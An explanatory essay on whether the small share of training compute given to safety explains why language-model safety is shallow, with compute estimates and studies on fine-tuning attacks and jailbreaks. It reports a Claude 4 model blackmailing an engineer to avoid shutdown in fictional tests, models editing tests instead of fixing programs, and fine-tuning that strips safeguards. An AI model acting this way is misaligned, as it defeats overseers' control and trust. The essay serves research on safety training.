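# The small share of training spent on safety, and whether it explains why safety training is shallow

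## The claim and the background it needs

Safety training is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to decline harmful requests or handle them safely. Some people also include training for honesty, rule-following and good character. Under either definition, it is a small part of the whole. Most of the effort goes into teaching the model to predict text and, increasingly, into reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and agent tasks, in which the model uses software tools over many steps.

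The safe behavior this produces is often shallow. Users can get around it with carefully written prompts, and people who can train a model further can easily remove it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a paper about moving safety material into the earliest stage of training, cites experiments in which as few as ten adversarial examples undid a model's safeguards. The intuitive explanation, that safety is shallow because it got so little of the training, combines several claims, and some of them could be true even if others are false.

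### The stages of training

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or chunks of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training shows the model text, compares its predictions with the tokens that came next, and adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) to improve its predictions.

Developers measure training in several units, including tokens, training examples and GPU-hours. A training example is a single item that the model learns from. It may be a long document or a one-line question with its answer, so counting examples can give a very different picture of a dataset from counting tokens. A GPU-hour, which measures computing effort, is one graphics processor reserved for one hour. Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute released the data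 and code for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that training the larger version, which has 32 billion weights, took 1,024 GPUs about 56 days. That is about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or $2.75 million at $2 an hour.

Pretraining comes first. Olmo 3's pretraining mix contains 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and similar text, and the model's only task is to predict each next token. This produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Nathan Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training. Given the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was", a base model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a web page might.

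Midtraining keeps the same task but changes the data. For Olmo 3, it covered 100 billion tokens, weighted toward mathematics, code and question answering, followed by a similar or smaller number of tokens from long documents. Developers can also add safety material at this stage. In OpenAI's March 2026 experiment, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on 230,000 synthetic documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs face a temptation and behave well. One is a film synopsis in which an AI monitor named Astra, reviewing another AI's code in a data center, chooses honesty over deception.

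Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model sees a prompt together with an answer to imitate; Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, with the finished poem attached. The model still predicts the next token, but only its errors on the answer count:

$$\text{loss on one example} = -\log p(a_1 \mid q) - \log p(a_2 \mid q, a_1) - \dots - \log p(a_n \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

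Here $q$ is the prompt, $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the tokens of the example answer, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given everything before it. Training lowers the sum of these losses over all the examples. The formula doesn't mark which examples are about safety, so a refusal enters the sum in the same way as a solution to an algebra problem. This is part of why people suspect that the number of examples matters. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model was trained on about 2.27 million examples.

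Each example in preference training pairs a prompt with two answers, one better than the other. In Lambert's illustration, the prompt is a question about why the sky is blue. The better answer explains that air scatters short wavelengths more, while the worse one trails off into "it's basically just physics". Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The older method first trains a separate reward model to score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Olmo 3's training used DPO on up to 200,000 pairs.

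In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts at a mathematics problem or programming task instead of copying a given answer. A program checks the final number or runs the code against tests, and the update makes successful attempts more likely. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used about 100,000 prompts, including some chat prompts for which another model graded the responses. Lambert describes a general trend toward more computing at every stage, with a growing share going to RLVR and, by 2026, to training on agent tasks.

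Developers add safety training at different stages of this sequence. Ettinger and colleagues mixed safety prompts into the SFT and preference data, alongside math and code. Other developers add safety tasks to reinforcement learning, or safety documents to the text-prediction stages.

### Three measures of depth

People who call safety training shallow tend to have one of three different failures in mind.

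Prompt robustness is how well a model's safe behavior holds up against adversarial prompts when its weights are unchanged. A tester tries disguised requests, role-play or persuasion and records the unsafe rate, which is the fraction of responses to harmful requests that a judge marks as giving real help.

Fine-tuning durability is how much further training it takes to remove the safe behavior. It matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain, though some companies also sell fine-tuning of their closed models. The broadest test so far is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, mostly by further training, and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. It scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing they were, and excluded any attack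 that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. On every model, the most damaging attack pushed the harmfulness score above 0.74. In a smaller trial, 64 harmful examples were enough to raise a 70-billion-weight Llama model's score to 0.93. Even fine-tuning on harmless data raised the scores somewhat. These scores measure how much damage a determined attacker can do rather than how much training the attacker needs, but attacks that take so little training leave little doubt that durability is low.

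Reach is how far safe behavior extends to situations unlike those in the safety training, with no attacker involved. Anthropic's Claude 4 had a problem with reach. In fictional tests where it worked as an agent with access to tools, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure mainly to gaps in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. That data had been good enough for models used mostly for chat, but what it taught did not carry over to a model working as an agent.

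A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another because a prompt attack searches over inputs without changing the weights, while fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. A model that refuses every known attack prompt may therefore stop refusing anything after a few steps of fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues criticize the standard safety benchmarks for using only prompts, which cannot detect this loss. A model that resists fine-tuning may also remain vulnerable to prompt attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes a method designed to survive hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but leaves explicit defense against adversarial inputs to future work.

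Safety training can produce an excellent test score without carrying over to unfamiliar situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like its blackmail test, and the blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that the model misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was never trained on those scenarios.

### Larsen's ethics class

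The clearest informal version of the "too little training" explanation is a short post by the AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen from early 2026. Larsen starts by observing that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can get a capable model to produce almost any string of tokens, whatever its goals. For example, one could train a model to say that it is a nice chatbot that would never cause a catastrophe. Presumably it would learn to say this in that setting, and not much else.

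Larsen compares alignment training with three ways of trying to teach people values. Making a student write "I won't do X" a hundred times usually does nothing. A single ethics class in high school rarely leaves anyone living by their favorite moral theory. Raising a child Catholic, with church, Sunday school and constant talk of Catholic morality at home, quite often does produce a committed Catholic. Larsen considers current alignment training most like the ethics class, because the vast majority of training has nothing to do with ethics. It is mostly pretraining and RLVR on mathematics and code, with some alignment training on the side.

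Larsen notices that the analogy combines two factors: the fraction of training aimed at a goal, and the extent to which training toward that goal also produced the capabilities. The Catholic child gets more moral instruction than the ethics student, and also learns how to get by in the world while receiving it. Larsen thinks the second factor explains more. The habits that drive a model's behavior over a long task will probably be those it picked up while learning to do long tasks. If the feedback during that learning didn't depend on whether the model acted ethically, separate ethics training may not change those habits. Larsen offers this as a hypothesis and says it needs more thought.

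One reply accepted the analogy but explained it differently, arguing that writing lines on a blackboard fails because it is nothing like the situations in which the student later has to behave. On this view, training would need to resemble deployment, and developers can arrange that for a language model far more easily than a school can for a student. Another commenter asked which part of current training most resembles the case that worries people, in which an AI manages a huge organization of its own copies and does research at speed. The commenter thought pretraining resembled it least, but saw no obvious winner between RLVR and alignment training, since both probably consist of much smaller tasks.

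Anthropic's results give this reply mixed support. Adding definitions of unneeded tools to the chat-based safety tasks substantially reduced misbehavior in the agent tests, as the resemblance view predicts. But the most efficient dataset Kutasov and colleagues found looked little like those tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, and 3 million tokens of it worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios modeled on the test.

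That finding fits better with a different objection to Larsen, that narrow training sometimes generalizes widely. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. If a little training can worsen a model's behavior that broadly, a small share of training does not guarantee a narrow effect. There is some evidence that beneficial training can generalize widely too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits and found improvements well outside the training domains, which also held up under adversarial pressure.

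Other commenters challenged the second factor. One argued that a model could learn to code under a flawless reward and still acquire drives that take no account of human control, because coding exercises never involve it. The same commenter thought capabilities and motives might be separable, so that careful alignment training at the beginning and end of capabilities training could make the learned habits serve good motives.

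Someone else pointed out that capabilities may come more from pretraining than from reinforcement learning, since reinforcement learning needs the base model to succeed at least occasionally. By Larsen's logic, alignment would then belong in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs to the pretraining mix improves a model's later alignment and complements post-training. When OpenAI tried a midtraining version, the documents helped on questions close to their content, but the effect disappeared on agent tasks.

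### Three claims in one

The explanation makes three claims:

1. The safety share, meaning safety training divided by all training in some stated unit, is small.
2. The small share causes the shallowness.
3. A larger share would deepen safety.

Testing the first claim means counting, though the answer depends on the unit and on what is included as safety training. The second claim requires a mechanism, or a comparison between models that differ in the share of training spent on safety and in little else. The natural test of the third is a dose-response study, which varies the amount of safety training, holds the rest fixed and measures the effect.

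The first claim can be true while the other two are false. Small amounts of training can have very large effects. Lambert estimates that InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained on about 10,000 example answers, 100,000 comparisons and 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. That is tiny compared with pretraining, yet it turned a text-completer into an assistant. What a model learns also depends on more than the amount of training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment fine-tuning, but the models ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents.

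The proposed mechanisms also differ in how much the small share of safety training would matter. If a fine-tuned model tends to drift back toward its pretraining distribution, an idea known as elasticity, the relative sizes of pretraining and fine-tuning could matter a great deal. If the problem is instead that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, more of the same training might only make those tokens more reliable.

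The second and third claims also don't imply each other. Extra safety data might help even if scarcity didn't make safety training shallow, because more training with a weak method can still do some good. Or scarcity might be the cause, but adding data at the end of training might come too late to fix it. Whether extra data helps may also depend on the measure, since it could improve prompt robustness and do nothing for durability.

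Larsen offers poor support for the third claim. If values come from whichever training built the capabilities, doubling a separate block of safety examples would do little, much like adding a second semester of ethics class. The remedy would have to change what the capability training itself rewards.

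## What counts as safety training

The share of training spent on safety depends on which training is counted. The narrow count includes only examples or tasks meant to teach the model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. The broad count adds training for honesty, rule-following, good character and not cheating on tasks. Both counts classify training by its purpose, so they are hard to apply to training that has several purposes.

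Suppose a developer post-trains a model on 1,000,000 examples: 50,000 refusals, 150,000 examples about honesty and rule-following, 300,000 general comparisons between two answers with harmlessness as one of the criteria, and 500,000 examples of mathematics, code and ordinary chat. Depending on the rule for what counts as safety training, its share of the total could range from 5% (refusals only) to 50% (the first three groups).

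| Counting rule | Examples counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow count | 50,000 | 5% |
| Broad count | 200,000 | 20% |
| Anything with a safety criterion | 500,000 | 50% |

Every row describes the same model, yet a critic could say that 5% of its training was for safety, the developer could say 50%, and both would have calculated correctly.

The share also depends on whether it is measured in examples or tokens. If refusals are 5% of post-training examples and average 100 tokens, while the other examples average 1,000, refusals make up only about 0.5% of post-training tokens. Including 10 trillion tokens of pretraining reduces their share to about one token in two million.

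### Safety mixed into other training

The 300,000 comparisons are the hardest part of the example to classify. In a general preference dataset, a person or a grading model picks the better of two answers using criteria such as accuracy, clarity and harmlessness. Harmlessness may settle the choice when the prompt asks about combining two medicines, but not when it asks for a shorter version of an email, since both answers are probably harmless. We could count only the comparisons that harmlessness decided, but we can't identify them from a dataset that records just the winning answer.

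Safety training looks easier to count in deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI developed for its reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes first training a model to be helpful, using no safety data, and then training it for safety in two stages.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI takes prompts that raise safety issues, puts the relevant part of its written safety policy in front of each one, and has a model reason about the policy and answer. Another model with access to the policy filters out bad results. OpenAI then deletes the policy text from the prompts and trains on what remains, so the model has to learn to recall the policy and reason about it. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a reward model with access to the policy scores the answers.

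OpenAI illustrates the result with a user who asks its o1 model, in a simple cipher, how to take untraceable payments for a website. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, identifies the cipher as a trick and works through the policy on facilitating wrongdoing, then refuses. OpenAI contrasts this with constitutional AI, an earlier method in which a model judges answers against written principles. The principles help produce the training labels, but the model being trained never sees them.

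OpenAI could count the safety data exactly because it forms a separate block. But training on that block relies on a reasoning ability that came from earlier training with no safety data, and OpenAI presents the method as a case of capability gains improving safety. The share of training spent on safety data leaves out what that earlier training contributed to safety.

OpenAI later built safe-completion training on top of deliberative alignment and used it for GPT-5. It was meant to address a weakness in refusal training, which teaches a model to judge the user's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives two requests for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

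Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. In the SFT stage, the model learns to choose between answering fully, giving only general guidance, and declining with an explanation and alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, each answer to a safety-related prompt gets a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

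Some invented scores illustrate how three answers to a borderline request might be rewarded. A complete answer with dangerous details might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. General guidance that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.7. Useful alternatives also raise the helpfulness score, so even a refusal can earn a high reward if it offers one.

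Because the reward is the product of $s$ and $h$, the value of extra safety depends on how helpful the answer is. Raising $s$ by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reward when $h$ is 0.9, but only 0.02 when $h$ is 0.2. We therefore can't say how much of the reward came from safety, as we could if the two scores were added. OpenAI could still count the prompts that receive this reward, but there is no natural way to divide the training on each prompt into a safety part and a helpfulness part.

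A narrow count that included only refusals would also miss a growing share of safety training, because the methods are changing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a move in post-training research from bare refusals toward explanations and safer alternatives. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in the kind of safety training, not the amount, and the safe-completion model was safer on requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends.

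Some developers also train on a document that describes how the model should behave in general, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents cover ordinary helpfulness as well as safety, so training on them is hard to assign to either count. Li and colleagues trained on 41 million tokens of synthetic documents discussing a specification, then on between 1,250 and 80,000 example conversations. The documents belong to midtraining and the conversations to post-training, so a count of post-training examples would leave the documents out. Tice recommends that developers pretrain for alignment as they do for capabilities, which would move some of this material into pretraining.

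The content of an example may not reveal what it teaches, either. Li and colleagues got different values from identical fine-tuning on conversations that only expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone sorting a dataset by topic would not classify those conversations as being about values.

Penalties for cheating are even harder to separate out. A model that has to make a program pass its tests may edit the tests instead of fixing the program. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions when they come up in other tasks. The broad count includes training against cheating, but it isn't clear how much of a coding task that covers. One could count every task where a penalty is possible, or only the attempts that incur one. Counting GPU-hours doesn't help much, because the model has to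 write its attempts whether or not anyone checks them for cheating. Even a developer with no interest in safety would want the penalty, since customers need programs that work.

Some safety work removes training data. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, for hazardous biological knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Such removal raises the safety share only slightly, because it shrinks the total without adding safety data.

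Companies often make a "helpful-only" version of a model for testing, but these versions aren't consistent enough for a developer to avoid these problems by subtracting the helpful-only version's training from the released model's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines the helpful-only version as one without any safeguards, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 mentions a helpful-only variant with "reduced safety training", which suggests that some remained. Wallace and colleagues made their helpful-only gpt-oss by adding training that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, so the difference between the two versions is the training used to remove the safety behavior.

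### Counting by outcome

Many safety scores improve when a model simply becomes more capable, so what counts as safety training should depend on the training's purpose, not just on whether it raises those scores. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often capability gains improve safety scores. The title refers to passing off such gains as safety progress.

They started with the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the results on a common scale in a table $B$, with one row per model, they found the weighting of the benchmarks, $PC_1$, that captured the most variation between models. This gave each model a single score:

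$$\text{capabilities score of model } i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

For the chat models, this one number accounted for about 71% of the variation. Ren and colleagues then checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to score worse on safety.

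| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to bypass refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
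| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By this standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA measure capability about as well as a capability benchmark does. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly track capability and the computing power used in training.

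Counting by outcome would therefore classify ordinary pretraining as safety training on some benchmarks, because it raises scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA, and as the opposite on others, because more capable models are more sycophantic and know more about weapons. These correlations across different models don't establish what any particular piece of training did, but they make a rising safety score poor evidence that safety training caused the increase.

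The models in the study predate reasoning models, and the jailbreak results may have changed since. OpenAI found that o1 resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-4o, and wrote in its GPT-6 Astra card that reasoning helps models follow safety policies and withstand attempts to bypass them. It is hard to tell how much of o1's improvement came from better reasoning, because o1 also went through deliberative alignment. Ren and colleagues expected some shifts like this and recommended rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

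In more recent work from OpenAI, Jagadeesh and colleagues found that training for beneficial behavior in health conversations also improved alignment scores outside health. They also mention that models trained on a lot of health data do especially well on alignment tests they weren't trained on. If that holds up, the boundary is even less clear, because a rule that defines safety training by its outcome would count medical data as a kind of safety data.

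If safety training means whatever makes a model safer, then more of it makes a model safer by definition. To test whether a larger share would help, researchers have to identify the safety training before they see the results. The narrow and broad counts are untidy, but they let researchers do this.

### What developers disclose

Applying either count to a commercial model requires information that the leading companies mostly don't publish. OpenAI is fairly open about where safety enters training, but its descriptions include no quantities. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to grading in reinforcement learning. In the system card, the company writes that it uses a large and varied set of examples to teach the Model Spec, as well as how to show common sense as an agent, respond to signs of mental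 health problems and resist malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads.

The descriptions also combine the two counts. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it had trained the model to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions. The narrow count includes training on refusals, but only the broad count includes training to stay within restrictions during an otherwise legitimate task. Some updates give even less detail. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as in the two previous cards.

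European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but the summary reveals little about how much of that data is for safety. Developers have to give the source and type of data, but for the amount of text they choose from only three size bands. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) selects the top band, more than 10 trillion tokens. It lists safety, reasoning and coding among the possible uses of synthetic data, but gives no amount for any of them.

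Anthropic is no more specific. In the Opus 5 card, it says post-training as a whole aims to produce an assistant whose behavior fits the values in Claude's constitution. Taken literally, this means a generous version of the broad count would include all of post-training, even the parts that teach the model to write better code. The card also groups choosing preferred answers, safety evaluation and adversarial testing together as work done by paid contractors, but doesn't give the amount of each. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data and methods for Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, as undisclosed.

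Even research on the effects of safety data can be vague about how much was used. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe their beneficial-trait data as "a small fraction" of an otherwise standard reinforcement learning mix. That fits the view that safety gets a small share, but it could mean 1% or 10%. Outsiders who quote a precise safety share for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 are guessing.

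## How much compute goes to post-training, and how much of that to safety

Some companies don't disclose how much safety training they do but publish enough to show how much compute went into post-training. Most safety training happens in post-training, so the post-training share is a rough ceiling on the safety share. For DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, post-training took 0.18% of training compute. Post-training has grown greatly since then, mainly through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and agent tasks. This raises the ceiling, but the safety share may not have risen.

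### Estimating training compute

Researchers usually measure compute in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. Pretraining takes about six operations per weight for every token. Two of them (a multiplication and an addition) go into the prediction, and the other four into working out how the weight should change. For a model with $N$ active weights and $D$ tokens of training text:

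$$C_{\text{pretraining}} \approx 6ND$$

Only active weights count, because some models use a fraction of their weights for any given token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion at a time, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its pretraining at 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

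Converting operations into GPU-hours also requires the chip's peak speed and its utilization, which is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining on Nvidia's H800 chips, which implies that each chip ran at about 35% of its peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied a similar formula to the same model and predicted 2.5 million GPU-hours for all of training, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. The method therefore works well when a developer publishes the number of weights and tokens.

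Reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. The model first has to write its attempts, at two operations per weight per token, and the update then processes those attempts at the usual six. If the model writes $T$ tokens in total:

$$C_{\text{RL}} \approx 2NT + 6NT = 8NT$$

Some methods add further passes through a reward model, or through an older copy of the model used to keep the new one from changing too fast. The main difficulty is $T$, which can be very large and which developers seldom publish. In its first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek's reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote 16 answers to every question, each up to 32,768 tokens long.

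Writing answers also makes poor use of the hardware, because the model produces one token at a time, while pretraining processes whole stretches of text at once. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume hardware utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining and SFT. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Reinforcement learning therefore takes up a larger share of GPU-hours than of operations. If it ran at 10% utilization and pretraining at 30%, reinforcement learning that used a tenth of the GPU-hours would account for less than 4% of the operations.

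### The growth of post-training

DeepSeek reports that V3 took 2,664,000 GPU-hours of pretraining, 119,000 to extend the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 of post-training. Post-training was therefore 0.18% of the total. That share seems a little low, because V3's post-training borrowed reasoning ability from a model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours don't appear to include the reinforcement learning that gave that model the ability.

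R1 starts from the same base model as V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 147,000 GPU-hours on top of that base. Of these, 101,000 went to R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning alone, 5,000 to creating SFT data, and 41,000 to training R1. The total is 5.5% of V3's pretraining hours. Without R1-Zero, the share would be 1.7%, but there is a good case for counting it because it generated the reasoning examples used at the start of R1's training.

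Outside estimates can be far off, even for a company as open as DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from May 2025, relied on an estimate that R1's reinforcement learning took about 2 trillion generated tokens and $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 20% of the cost of pretraining V3. The operation count follows from the token count, since 8 × 37 billion × 2 trillion is about $6 \times 10^{23}$. But R1-Zero and R1 together used 142,000 GPU-hours, and even at full 16-bit speed the chips could have done only about $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations. At 20% utilization, they would have done about a sixth of the estimate.

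The figures are even smaller for other reasoning models of the period. Nvidia disclosed 140,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Epoch AI converts this to about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations, roughly 0.4% of the $4 \times 10^{25}$ used to train the Llama model that Nvidia started from. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning with 90 steps of reinforcement learning, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. If attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess from a graph, the whole stage used less than 0.01% as much compute as pretraining. Both models had first been trained to imitate reasoning written by other companies' models, so a low figure doesn't mean that producing good reasoning from scratch takes this little compute.

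OpenAI has disclosed only relative amounts. A chart from its launch of o3 shows ten times as much training compute as for o1, though this almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning alone. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimates the total training cost of the first reasoning models at roughly 1.01 times the cost of the base model. On that assumption, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would bring the total to only about 1.1 times the base model's cost, which helps explain why reinforcement learning grew so fast.

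Growth in reinforcement learning becomes expensive once it uses as much compute as pretraining. In July 2025, xAI's launch video for Grok 4 included a chart suggesting that Grok had reached that point. The chart is weak evidence, but it's the only figure of this kind from a leading American company. In November 2025, Ord doubted that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had quite reached the same point, though he thought they were probably close.

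A month later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gave a firmer number, a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. Elsewhere, the paper applies the same figure to reinforcement learning alone. The equivalent for V3 was 0.19%, so the ratio grew more than fiftyfold in a year.

| Model | Training counted | Relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | All post-training | 0.19% of GPU-hours | Disclosed |
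| DeepSeek-R1 | All post-training, with R1-Zero | 5.5% of GPU-hours | Calculated from disclosed hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Under 0.01% of operations | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Reinforcement learning | About 0.4% of operations | Estimated from disclosed hours |
| First reasoning models | Reinforcement learning | About 1% | Estimated by Ord |
| Grok 4 | Reinforcement learning | About 100% | Suggested by xAI's chart |
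| DeepSeek-V3.2 | All post-training | Over 10% of cost | Disclosed |

Pretraining has kept growing too. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro, the larger model in its V4 series, on more than 32 trillion tokens with 49 billion active weights. By the six-operations rule, that is at least $9.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, nearly three times as many as for V3. Post-training would have to grow by the same factor to keep its share. V4's post-training compute is also harder to count, because a fair total would include the separate expert models that DeepSeek trained by SFT and reinforcement learning, whose skills it then combined in a single model.

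### Bounds on the safety share

If all safety training happens in post-training, the safety share is the product of two fractions:

$$\frac{\text{safety}}{\text{all training}} = \frac{\text{post-training}}{\text{all training}} \times \frac{\text{safety}}{\text{post-training}}$$

The second fraction can't exceed 1, so safety training took at most 0.18% of V3's GPU-hours, even under the broad count. If a fifth of V3's post-training had been for safety, the share would have been about 0.04%.

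We can get a tighter bound for R1 under the narrow count. In the second of R1's two reinforcement learning stages, DeepSeek used general prompts and learned reward models only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. If this stage took all 41,000 of R1's GPU-hours and every step used the same amount of compute, those 400 steps took about 9,600 GPU-hours, or 0.33% of the 2.93 million that went into R1 and its base model.

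Most of that wasn't safety training either. The general prompts included 12,000 about harmlessness and 66,000 about helpfulness. If computing time were proportional to the number of prompts, safety would get about 1,500 GPU-hours, which is 1% of post-training and 0.05% of all training. The true figure is probably lower, because the 41,000 hours also covered the earlier stage, and the last 400 steps included reasoning tasks too.

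SFT adds very little to the compute spent on safety. In R1's SFT data, the general category, which covered writing, factual questions, role-play and similar tasks, made up 22% of the examples but only 6% of the tokens, about 250 million. Even if that whole category had been about safety and the model had trained on it three times, this would have taken around 0.005% of the operations used to pretrain V3.

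These bounds exclude safety material in the text-prediction stages, but including the amounts used so far would hardly change them. The 340 million tokens of synthetic documents in OpenAI's midtraining experiment would have been about 0.002% of V3's pretraining data. A developer would need to add hundreds of times as much before text prediction made up most of the compute used for safety.

The bounds are much looser for newer models. When post-training uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining, safety training could make up at most about 9% of the total, and if the two use the same amount, at most 50%. Nothing suggests that any developer's safety share is close to these limits. For the fully documented open models, though, safety training used a tiny share of compute, which supports the first part of the "too little training" explanation.

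### How safety can lose share while post-training grows

Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of compute for pretraining and 10 for post-training, 2 of which go to safety. For its next model, it doubles safety training and greatly expands reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

| | First model | Next model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Safety training | 2 | 4 |
| Other post-training | 8 | 96 |
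| Safety as a share of post-training | 20% | 4% |
| Safety as a share of all training | 0.20% | 0.36% |

In the next model, safety's share of post-training falls by four fifths, while its share of all training nearly doubles. Which share matters depends on why safety training is shallow. If pretraining pulls a model back toward its old behavior, safety training competes with all of pretraining, and the next model is slightly better off. If Thomas Larsen is right that a model's lasting habits come from whatever training taught it to do long tasks, safety training competes with the other 96 units of post-training, and the next model is much worse off.

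The published accounts suggest that DeepSeek's post-training has moved in this direction. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialist models in six areas (mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search), as well as on writing and general question answering. It then trained the final model on their output. A single stage of reinforcement learning followed, mixing reasoning, agent tasks and what *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls human alignment. None of the six areas is safety. Some safety training may be part of the alignment training, in which a model grades each answer against criteria written for that prompt, but there is no way to work out how much.

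One reason for the imbalance is that training on mathematics and code can use more compute before it goes wrong. A program that checks a final number scores answers the same way however long training lasts, but a learned reward model has flaws that the model in training gradually finds and exploits. *DeepSeek-R1* documents a case in which the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, so DeepSeek used the learned rewards only in the last 400 steps. That reward model judged helpfulness, so the case isn't direct evidence about safety rewards. But any safety reward that relies on a learned judge could have the same problem, and training on it for longer might make the model worse.

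Safety's share of compute also depends on the length of answers. V3.2 used an average of 16,000 tokens per answer on a high-school mathematics competition and 42,000 on competitive programming problems, while a refusal needs far fewer. If one prompt in ten concerned safety, and answers to those prompts averaged 1,000 tokens while the rest averaged 16,000, safety would account for 0.7% of the tokens the model generated. As developers move to longer agent tasks, that percentage falls further even if they keep every safety prompt.

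There is also a commercial reason. DeepSeek saw steady gains in performance as it extended reinforcement learning and expects more from a larger budget.

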